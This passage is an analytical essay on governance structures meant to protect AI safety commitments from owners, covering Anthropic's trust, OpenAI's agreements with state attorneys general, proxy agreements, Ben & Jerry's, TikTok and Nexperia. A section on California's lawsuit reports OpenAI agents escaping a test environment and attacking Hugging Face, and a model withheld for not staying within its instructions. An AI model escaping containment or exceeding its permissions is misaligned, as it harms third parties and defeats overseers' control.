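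Unlike the trustees, the founders have a large financial stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder as holding between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. This gives them a strong reason to protect the company's value, though they need another year's profit less than most investors do.

#### When stockholders can change the trust

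In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe in case the experiment in governance went wrong. Critics worried that it defeated the trust's purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders might be able to overrule or abolish the trust, and that outsiders could not tell how easily.

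Anthropic's charter did not settle whether stockholders could override the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of one version, found two ways for stockholders to change the trust's powers. They could win separate majorities in several classes, including 75 percent of most of the voting preferred stock, or they could win 85 percent of all votes, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares. Investors with just over 15 percent of those votes could therefore block the 85 percent vote. But the analysis also concluded that the Class T shares would last until the trust agreed to convert them. In October 2026, loops reached a similar conclusion about the current charter and inferred that any stockholder override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026),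 a *Wall Street Journal* report in German, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

Anthropic's prospectus introduced Class E, a share class for employees that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, outside investors can no longer remove the trustees on their own, but insiders can. This would protect well against a cloud company that wants a model released early, but poorly against Anthropic changing its own mind. The trust was already in place in February 2026, when the company withdrew its pledge to pause, and did not prevent the withdrawal.

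The founders' majority is temporary. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Ordinary stockholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Directors would also start serving staggered three-year terms, which slow board takeovers, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The trust would keep its majority and have more power than it does now.

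None of these rules reduces Anthropic's need for computing power. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand before the offering. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, by Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, reports that the offering and an accompanying private share sale raised another $107.3 billion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker AMD took part in the private sale. A supplier with no vote can still be slow to deliver chips, and the trust does not protect against that.

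### Foreign owners of American defence contractors

The US government requires a stricter structure when a foreign company owns an American firm that handles military secrets. Under 32 CFR § 117.11, this applies if the foreign owner could influence the firm in a way that endangers classified information or contracts, even if it has never tried to. Without an approved plan to limit that influence, the firm cannot get or keep the security clearance it needs.

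The firm first declares its foreign owners, debts, income and directors to the government, usually through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The agency considers how sensitive the work is and how the owner's home country behaves, including its record of economic espionage. It then negotiates an agreement. There are three main kinds of agreement for firms that a foreign parent owns or effectively controls.

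Under a special security agreement, the parent can put its own representatives on the subsidiary's board, but outside directors must outnumber them. The outside directors are American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to either company, and the government must approve them. They and cleared executives form a permanent committee that oversees classified work and exports, and the parent's representatives cannot sit on it. The parent still takes part in most commercial decisions, such as budgets and strategy. Because the parent keeps this influence, the subsidiary may need a special government finding before it can see the most sensitive material, including top-secret information, although Congress has exempted some firms whose owners are in closely allied countries. BAE Systems, the British arms maker, runs its American subsidiary under such an agreement.

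Under a proxy agreement, the parent keeps its shares but transfers its voting rights to proxy holders, who must meet the same tests of citizenship, clearance and independence. The proxy holders become directors and exercise the rights of an owner. They decide whom to hire, what to bid for and how to run the business, without taking instructions from the parent. The firm can then work on classified contracts without the extra restrictions.

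A voting trust goes one step further, because the parent also transfers legal title to its shares to the trustees. In practice the two are very similar. The parent keeps the financial benefit of ownership under both, and the agreement can require its consent to five kinds of decision:

- selling the business or a substantial part of its assets
- pledging or mortgaging the firm's shares
- merging or reorganising the firm
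- dissolving it
- filing for bankruptcy

These decisions concern whether the parent's investment survives, and they give the parent no say in how the firm does its work. The regulation also requires a firm under a proxy agreement or voting trust to have the organisation and finances to operate as a viable business independently of its owner. Otherwise the parent could give up all its votes and still control the firm by withholding cash.

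The government supervises the arrangement continuously. The firm needs written plans for controlling technology and monitoring electronic communication with its parent, and the outside directors or proxy holders review contacts between the two. Every year the firm reports on its compliance and meets DCSA to discuss it. If the parent oversteps, DCSA can invalidate the firm's clearance without having to win a lawsuit, which stops the firm from winning new classified work and puts much of its revenue at risk.

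An AI laboratory could borrow most of this arrangement. Its funder could keep the profits and the right to sell the company, while proxy holders decided when a model was safe to release. It would be harder to find an enforcer with the Pentagon's motives. The Pentagon wants the agreement to work because it protects the Pentagon's own secrets, and it can easily punish a breach because it pays the firm. A public that relies on a safety test has neither that incentive nor that power. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well these agreements have worked, since DCSA rarely discloses how often a parent has tried to interfere.

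### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's is the longest public test of an independent board inside a larger company. Unilever bought the Vermont ice cream company, known for its political campaigns, for $326 million in 2000. The sale agreement gave the new subsidiary an eleven-member board. Unilever could appoint only two of the members, and the independent directors chose their own successors.

The agreement gave this board "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever, the owner, had primary responsibility for finance and operations. It also held the residual control right, because the agreement gave it primary responsibility for everything not assigned to the board. Unilever chose the chief executive, but had to consult the board in good faith first.

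For two decades the division of authority mostly worked. Ben & Jerry's campaigned for same-sex marriage and against police violence, and Unilever did not interfere. The campaigns cost Unilever little and probably helped sell ice cream.

#### Sales in Israeli-occupied territory

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Occupied Palestinian Territory because it considered sales there inconsistent with its values. This was expensive for Unilever because several American states have laws against boycotting Israel, and some of their pension funds began to sell their Unilever holdings. Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence, refused to stop supplying the settlements and sued. In June 2022 Unilever sold him the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel, and he continued selling in both Israel and the occupied territory under the brand's Hebrew and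 Arabic names.

The board argued that where a company sells its product can be a moral question, and that the sale agreement gave the board authority over such questions. It also claimed that Unilever could not let someone else use the brand in ways the board considered harmful to the brand. Unilever replied that licences, distribution and the sale of a business unit are financial and operational decisions, which the contract reserved for the owner.

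The text supports both readings, because stopping sales in a territory is an operational act done for a social reason. A broad reading of "operations" would cover nearly everything the board might want to do, since a company can hardly pursue a mission without buying, selling or making something. A broad reading of "social mission" could extend just as far into operations. The contract gave each side primary responsibility but included no rule for cases where their responsibilities overlapped.

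Ben & Jerry's sued in July 2022 to block the transfer. In August, federal judge Andrew Carter refused to suspend it because he thought the predicted harm to the brand was too speculative. He did not decide which side had read the contract correctly. The parties settled that December, and Zinger kept the business. This was an override by the test used for other cases, because Ben & Jerry's had announced a commitment and would have kept it if Unilever had not sold the business.

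#### Public statements and removals

In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again. It alleged that Unilever had silenced it four times, when it tried to call for a ceasefire in Gaza, support the admission of Palestinian refugees, defend student protesters and oppose American military aid to Israel. According to the complaint, Unilever had promised in the 2022 settlement to respect the board's responsibility for the social mission. In later filings Ben & Jerry's added that Unilever had blocked a post mentioning Donald Trump.

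The board has a stronger case for controlling public statements than for controlling a distribution contract, because making a statement takes almost no resources and speaking out is close to the core of what Ben & Jerry's had always done. Unilever argued that the mission the parties agreed on in 2000 did not include a right to take sides on every divisive subject, and that such statements could endanger employees and the wider business. The agreement gives Unilever some support by describing the social mission as "historical," but it also allows the mission to evolve, and Ben & Jerry's had been campaigning on war and military spending since the 1980s.

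In March 2025 Ben & Jerry's told the court that Unilever was removing the ice cream company's chief executive, David Stever, because he had supported the social mission, and that Unilever had not properly consulted the board. Unilever said it had wanted the board to take part in the agreed process. Stever left. Even on the board's own reading, its right to be consulted did not allow it to keep him. In September Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned and said the independence promised in 2000 was gone.

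That December, Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum had already announced that Anuradha Mittal, who chaired Ben & Jerry's independent board, no longer met the criteria for serving. It cited an outside audit that found weak financial controls at the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity where she was a trustee. Mittal rejected the accusation and refused to resign. A few days after its shares began trading, Magnum announced new governance rules for Ben & Jerry's, including a nine-year limit on directors' service. Mittal and two other independent directors, Daryn Dodson and Jennifer Henderson, had served longer and lost their seats.

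Magnum could point out that nine years is a common standard. Britain's corporate governance code treats longer service as a reason to doubt that a director is still independent. The directors could answer that the agreement let them choose their own successors, and that this right means little if the owner can invent new qualifications. The timing favours the directors, because Magnum introduced the limit while the board was suing its parent. But a term limit would have been reasonable in 2000, and if the parties had agreed on one then, Magnum would have had no opportunity to introduce its own.

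Ben & Jerry's therefore began 2026 with a new owner, without three experienced independent directors and with its lawsuit undecided. Magnum said it remained committed to the social mission, and it refused to sell Ben & Jerry's to investors gathered by Ben Cohen, the other founder. Because the board sues in the name of Ben & Jerry's, new directors who got on better with Magnum could drop the case.

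### Guardians whom nobody can remove

Directors or trustees whom an owner cannot control may not be accountable to anyone else either. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's chose one another for 25 years. They spoke for the company on foreign policy, although no customer, employee or citizen had elected them, and Unilever's investors bore the financial cost when states objected. Anthropic's trustees also choose their successors, and they help to decide who runs a company whose products could affect billions of people. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust's appointees to Anthropic's board in October 2026 were a co-founder of Netflix, the head of a drug company and a former White House official. Members of the public who doubted that these directors understood the risks had nobody to complain to.

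Guardians can also fail without bad intentions. They may lose interest, leave a seat empty for months, or enjoy their position too much to risk losing it. They probably share with owners the taste for control that Fehr and colleagues found in their experiments. If guardians veto a release that would have been safe, they deprive people of the model's benefits.

Letting a funder dismiss the guardians is a poor way to hold them accountable, because the funder answers to its own investors, who profit from the override. It is better to make the guardians accountable to someone with no stake in the release. A defence contractor's proxy holders meet with the government every year, and OpenAI's foundation answers to two state attorneys general. Anthropic's lawyers described a weaker version in 2023, under which the trust could be enforced by the company itself or by stockholders who had held a large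 enough stake for long enough. It is weaker because none of these enforcers is the public, and most of them would gain from higher profits.

Government supervision is also risky, because an agency that approves guardians can favour people who will not obstruct it. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a laboratory would have reason to worry about who approved its proxy holders. Narrow powers reduce the harm that any bad guardian can do. Three foolish or captured guardians can do some damage if they can only delay a release until a named test is complete, but far less than if they control the whole company. Fixed terms, published reasons for decisions and removal by a court for serious misconduct would also help, provided that the parties write them in at the start.

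### Which question decided each case

| | Who can amend it? | Who appoints the guardians? | Who can go to court? | Who controls the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders, normally by majority | Stockholders elect the directors | Stockholders with 2 percent, or $2 million of shares if listed | Investors and lenders |
| Anthropic's trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The trustees choose their successors | The company and large long-term stockholders, under the terms described in 2023 | Investors, customers and suppliers of computing power |
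| Proxy agreement | The parent needs the government's agreement | The government must approve each proxy holder | The government can withdraw the clearance without suing | The firm must be able to survive without its parent |
| Ben & Jerry's board | Owner and board by contract, but Magnum imposed new rules | Independent directors by contract, within Magnum's new rules | The board, in the company's name | The owner |

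At xAI, whoever controlled the votes could amend the charter to drop the public benefit commitment, and no outsider could object or even notice.

Unilever's ownership of the business in Israel decided the dispute over sales in occupied territory. The board had a contract, a majority of the seats and access to a court, but Unilever had already sold the business to Zinger by the time a judge considered the matter. In the 2025 dispute over public statements, control over appointments mattered more. The owner did not need to win the argument if it could replace the chief executive and disqualify the directors who disagreed with it.

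Of the four structures, only the proxy agreement is protective on every question, because the government, an outside party, backs each protection. The government also pays for the work, which makes its threat to withdraw the clearance credible.

Anthropic's trust has not yet faced an open conflict with an investor. Its empty seat in 2026 shows that appointments could decide such a conflict if the trustees are slow to make them. If the trustees act promptly, the most likely way to defeat them is by amendment. The founders and employees who have so far promised to respect the trustees are best placed to do this.

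## Regulators, courts and monitors as outside enforcers

An outside enforcer, such as a regulator or a court, can impose a penalty that the dominant party cannot waive, a power that guardians inside a company lack. In the invented case, the funder can replace guardians who object to an early release, but it cannot waive a fine.

An enforcer needs standing, information and the willingness to act. Suppose an attorney general has standing to seek a $30 million penalty if the funder skips the test. She has an 80 percent chance of finding out and, if she does, a 60 percent chance of suing and winning. That makes the chance of a penalty 48 percent and the expected penalty $14.4 million. Together with the $18 million that the laboratory's trust is worth to the funder, this exceeds the $30 million the funder would gain by skipping the test, so the test goes ahead. If the funder hides its records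 well enough to cut her chance of finding out to 30 percent, the expected penalty falls to $5.4 million and the funder skips the test. If she has no standing, the expected penalty is zero even if she is certain to find out.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, had standing to object because both supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

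After Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed the company, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. On paper this makes the foundation the dominant party. But it relies on the company for staff and technology, and in November 2023 its board could not make the dismissal of the chief executive last. The two states therefore asked for undertakings that would protect the foundation from its own subsidiary and the subsidiary's investors. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to the restructuring on these conditions:

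- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company's mission is identical to the foundation's.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
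- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least one more of the foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement, requires the company to get the foundation's written approval before it changes its stated mission, sells a material part of its assets or, with some exceptions, creates new shares that vote for directors. A separate contract must give the safety committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The company must also report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the state attorney general's office every quarter.

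The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the foundation's expense. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's consent, but the foundation's control is less secure. Bonta gets notice of a change of control but no veto, so he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or a court. The foundation's powers last only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board can give them up. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach.

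*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by campaigners critical of the restructuring, counts 11 foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. OpenAI met the requirement for a second separate director on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had already called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Shared directors know what the company is doing, but if the foundation ever had to refuse a company request, most of its directors would have helped to make that request.

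### Enforcement since the restructuring

As far as the public knows, the committee has not used its power to halt a release. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems on the decision but does not mention the committee. Staff may have withheld the model because they expected the committee to object, so the committee's power may have had an effect without being used. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, but they could if the committee published its decisions.

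The campaigners also argue that the memorandum obliges the foundation to staff the committee properly, though it has no explicit term to that effect. It requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. A committee short of evaluators therefore has a contractual way to get them, provided that directors who also sit on the company's board are willing to insist.

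In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta investigated, and on 16 November he sued both OpenAI Group and the foundation. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading the public about their safeguards and of creating a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own promises. Neither claim is for breach of the October memorandum, and neither requires him to show that an investor overrode anyone.

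The suit shows how much an enforcer depends on information from the company it supervises. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta alleges that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that every major laboratory faced the same problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta is right, quarterly meetings did not give him the information he needed, and he had to use subpoenas and then a lawsuit.

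The size of the possible fines depends on how the court counts violations. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the company and the foundation would together owe only $400,000. The total would be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement separately. California's courts counted in a similar way in a case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic implants and imposed penalties of about $302 million. California is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and for an order that it test its models safely, and either could cost far more than the fines.

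Bonta had reasons not to sue OpenAI. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta had also bargained in the memorandum for OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state. An attorney general who wants a company to stay has a reason not to drive it away with a lawsuit, though voters alarmed by rogue AI agents give him a reason to act.

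Other enforcers have different incentives. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party (Mother Jones, *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump*, 2026). On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, over similar incidents. They rely on the same consumer law as Bonta (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026), but private plaintiffs, unlike him, must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice it is suing over.

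### *Musk v. OpenAI*

A private enforcer can also lose because it waits too long. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused its leaders of breaching a charitable trust by using the nonprofit's work for private gain, and accused Microsoft of helping them. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to give the foundation up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and dismantle the for-profit company.

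The outcome of the trial depended on when the alleged breach happened. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. According to the Daily Journal, Musk replied that the breach was complete, or that he learned of it, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its caps on investors' profits. He had to show that his claims arose after cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim.

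On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, or whether one existed. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk had no trust to enforce because he gave his money without conditions. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jury did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped in any breach. Musk said he would appeal.

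Time limits on lawsuits are useful because investors and employees eventually need to know that a company's structure is settled. But they make it harder to enforce a commitment that erodes gradually, because each step may look too small to sue over and the time limit may start running at the first one. Musk was also an awkward representative of the public interest, since he owned a rival AI company, and OpenAI called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Still, the trial revealed much of the evidence about Microsoft's part in the 2023 crisis, which no regulator had published.

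### Project Texas and the TikTok joint venture

Project Texas was an attempt to give an enforcer continuous access from the start, whereas a subpoena recovers information after something has gone wrong. The video app TikTok, with about 170 million American users, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. American officials feared that China's government could make ByteDance hand over users' data or change what users saw. TikTok promised that neither would happen, but it was subordinate to ByteDance, which itself had to obey Beijing.

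In August 2022 TikTok offered the US government a detailed draft agreement. It had four main safeguards:

- **Data custody:** a new subsidiary, TikTok US Data Security, would keep Americans' private data in the cloud of the software company Oracle and control access to it.
- **Code inspection:** Oracle would examine TikTok's source code and build the app from the code it had examined, so that ByteDance could not substitute another version.
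- **Approved directors:** the US government would have to approve the subsidiary's directors, and ByteDance would have no part in running it.
- **Shutdown power:** the government could suspend TikTok in the United States if the companies broke specified terms.

Outside auditors and monitors would check the rest. TikTok began to carry out parts of the plan without waiting for approval and says it spent more than $2 billion on them. The plan resembles the agreements that protect American defence contractors from foreign owners. The shutdown power was a large enough penalty to deter almost any breach.

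The government nevertheless rejected the plan because it did not think it could detect a breach. TikTok's source code had about two billion lines, which Oracle estimated would take three years to review, and ByteDance's engineers kept changing it. ByteDance would still have received some American data for business purposes, and the algorithm that recommends videos to users would still have depended on work in China. Officials also distrusted ByteDance, which admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained journalists' user data while trying to trace leaks.

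TikTok fairly objected that officials had stopped negotiating seriously without explaining what was wrong with the draft, and that they had no public evidence of China manipulating content in the United States. By the government's standard, hardly any large software company could prove it would keep a promise. But the shutdown power would have deterred ByteDance only if the company expected to be caught, and a small change to an algorithm could influence millions of people without leaving an obvious trace.

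Congress passed a law in April 2024 that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it by 19 January 2025. On 6 December 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the law, assuming without deciding that it had to pass the strictest constitutional test. The judges accepted the government's view that it lacked both the visibility and the resources to enforce the draft agreement. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law under a less demanding test. It relied on the risk to Americans' data and did not need the argument about manipulated content. Neither court had to find that ByteDance had already broken its promises to protect American data.

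The sale closed a year late, on 22 January 2026, as a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, each hold 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit of 20 percent. Other investors, including some existing backers of ByteDance, hold the remaining 35.1 percent. Americans have a majority on the seven-member board.

The joint venture controls Americans' data and content moderation. It also retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm on American data, inside Oracle's cloud. But ByteDance reportedly still owns the underlying algorithm and licenses it to the venture, and ByteDance companies still run TikTok's US advertising and online shopping. The 2024 law forbade cooperation with ByteDance on operating the algorithm after a sale, so critics in Congress questioned the licence. President Trump had declared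 in September 2025 that the deal met the law's requirements.

Under Project Texas, a monitor would have watched software that ByteDance still controlled. Now the venture operates the American version, so ByteDance has fewer chances to interfere. But Oracle's role is more troubling than it was, because it checks the system's security while owning 15 percent of the business, and it profits when TikTok grows. A monitor with no shares would have less reason to overlook a problem.

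### Nexperia: retaliation against an enforcer

TikTok's owner could do little to hurt the United States, but a smaller state may be hurt when it enforces its demands. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, which is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and makes simple chips that cars need in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions for a year, because he feared that its technology and production would leave Europe.

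The next day, an Amsterdam court for company disputes suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, at the request of Nexperia's European executives. It soon gave an independent director the deciding vote and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation, citing signs that Zhang had a conflict of interest and that Nexperia had stopped following arrangements it had made with the ministry. If the investigation confirms this, the owner will have overridden commitments to a regulator. Wingtech denies wrongdoing and blames geopolitical bias. It can point to court records showing that American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid American export restrictions.

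China retaliated within days, barring exports on 4 October from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. Honda cut production in North America, and European carmakers warned that they might have to halt production too. Beijing began granting exemptions in November, after the Chinese and American presidents met. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order and called this a gesture of goodwill.

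The minister had standing and information, but retaliation made it harder for him to stay willing to enforce. It fell mainly on carmakers, who had no part in the dispute and strong reason to want it to end. The court kept its measures in place, probably because judges are not responsible for car production. But it could not make a factory in China obey, because an enforcer can secure a commitment only over the people and assets within its reach. The Chinese unit stopped taking instructions from Nijmegen, and Nexperia's European side stopped sending it the silicon wafers it needed.

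### When a statute imposes the duty

OpenAI's undertakings and Project Texas both began as negotiations with one company. A statute puts a partner in a stronger position because its owner cannot lawfully order it to break the law. Directors who insist on the six-week test when it is only the laboratory's policy are disobeying the funder. Once a statute requires the test, they would break the law by dropping it at the funder's request, and in Delaware directors who knowingly have a company break the law breach their duty to it, even when doing so is profitable. An employee who refuses to falsify the results can also give the funder a much better reason.

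A statute also binds rivals, so the funder has less to gain from an early launch. The partner's protection depends on what the statute requires, and the EU's AI Act is the most demanding of the three laws compared here. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The European Commission can demand documents, examine a model itself and order its withdrawal from the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

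New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's first version also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois SB 315 takes a similar approach but appears to provide more information, because it adds independent audits. These would help an enforcer who, like Bonta, otherwise depends on what the company chooses to disclose.

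The difference in fines matters to a funder that expects to gain $30 million. If its laboratory has worldwide sales of $10 billion, the European fine could reach $300 million, and even a 10 percent chance of paying that much would cancel the gain. New York's largest fine is less than $30 million, so it would not cancel the gain even if the funder were certain to pay it.

A law that makes a company follow its own plan still lets the owner avoid a commitment by having the plan changed. The funder cannot order the laboratory to ignore a published six-week test, but it may be able to order a new plan with a two-week test. The laboratory would then have to publish the new plan, so the public would at least learn of the change. The European duty is harder to avoid this way because the Commission can judge whether two weeks of testing were enough.

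### When the state waives its own law

A statute can restrain a parent company, but it does not restrain a state that can repeal it or decline to enforce it. Congress allowed the president to extend TikTok's deadline once, by 90 days, if a sale was under way. On 20 January 2025, three days after the Supreme Court upheld the law, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he kept extending the pause until the joint venture closed. His attorney general assured technology companies that they would face no liability for keeping TikTok running. Citizens worried about their data had no obvious standing to make Trump enforce the law.

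Trump had some justification for the delay, since it ended in a sale and cutting off 170 million users overnight would have been drastic. But the companies learned that they could safely ignore a deadline that Congress had set and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld, as long as the president wanted them to.

One government cannot always waive another's law. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. But he cannot repeal those laws himself or tell Bonta to drop a case. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) lists three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. Congress, however, could pass a law that displaces the states' rules. New York's duties would then lapse even if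 its legislators wanted to keep them. Bonta's suit might survive because it rests on consumer and nuisance laws that apply to every business.

Waiver is a greater danger when the state is the dominant party. The judges who ruled on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic were mostly interpreting statutes that Congress can rewrite. A safety law can also exempt the military from the start. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a developer under pressure from a European defence ministry could not cite it to justify refusing.

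## Voting rules, shared controls and exit rights in AI joint ventures

A statute cannot protect a safety commitment from a state that is free to waive it. But states and companies that need one another's money, chips or researchers can form a joint venture and agree that no member may release a model alone. How well that agreement restrains the strongest member depends on the voting rule, who holds the model, and what the weaker members can do if they are outvoted.

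### Three members and one release

Suppose A, B and C develop a model together and hold 60, 25 and 15 percent of the votes. They have publicly promised to test it for six weeks before release. After two weeks, A wants to release it.

A holds 60 percent of the votes, B holds 25 percent and C holds 15 percent. Under a simple majority rule, A decides alone. If a decision takes two-thirds of the votes, A needs either B or C. If it takes 80 percent, A needs B, and C's votes make no difference, because A and B have 85 percent together while A and C have only 75 percent.

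Needing a partner's vote restrains A only if that partner is hard to persuade. Suppose A would gain $30 million from an early release, and B would consent for $12 million and C for $3 million. If approval requires two-thirds of the vote, A can pay C and ignore B. If it requires 80 percent, A has to pay B but can still afford to. The public is safe only if the member whose vote A needs cares more about the test than the money.

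The default outcome when a vote fails matters more than the voting threshold. The table compares an agreement that forbids a release until the members approve it with one that allows a release until the members block it.

| Votes required | If a vote is needed to permit the release | If a vote is needed to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | A can release alone | A can block the stop |
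| Two-thirds | A needs B or C | A can block the stop |
| 80 percent | A needs B | A can block the stop |

B and C have only 40 percent between them, so they cannot pass a motion to stop A under any of these rules. A higher threshold would make stopping A even harder. A supermajority requirement therefore restrains A only when A needs approval to act.

A rule for stopping releases can work if a minority can use it. Letting any 25 percent of the votes stop a release gives B the same veto as requiring 80 percent to permit one. But if B doesn't act, because its representative is ill or A hides its plans, the release waits under the permission rule and goes ahead under the stopping rule.

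Under a permission rule, B could refuse to approve a safe model until A paid B, and users would lose the model's benefits in the meantime. The same default would also be wrong for the testing budget. If the members had to approve that budget each year, A could end the test by voting no, so the agreement should continue last year's funding until the members vote to change it. The agreement must also prevent A from amending the voting rules alone.

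### How Intelsat restrained its largest member

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, used weighted votes and a permission rule. The United States led in satellite technology when Intelsat's members signed its interim agreements in 1964. The US member was Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 law.

The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gives the American company Comsat 61.0 percent of the votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the American share at 60.1 percent, but the quotas in the annex add up to 100 only if it is 61.0.

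Intelsat's governing committee tried to act unanimously. If it could not, a simple majority settled ordinary questions, so Comsat could win alone. But fourteen listed matters, including budgets, satellite launches, contracts above $500,000 and the committee's own rules of procedure, required at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. In practice, Comsat needed 12.5 votes from its partners, which Britain and France could supply together but Britain could not supply alone. Comsat could also veto these matters, because the other members together held only 39 votes.

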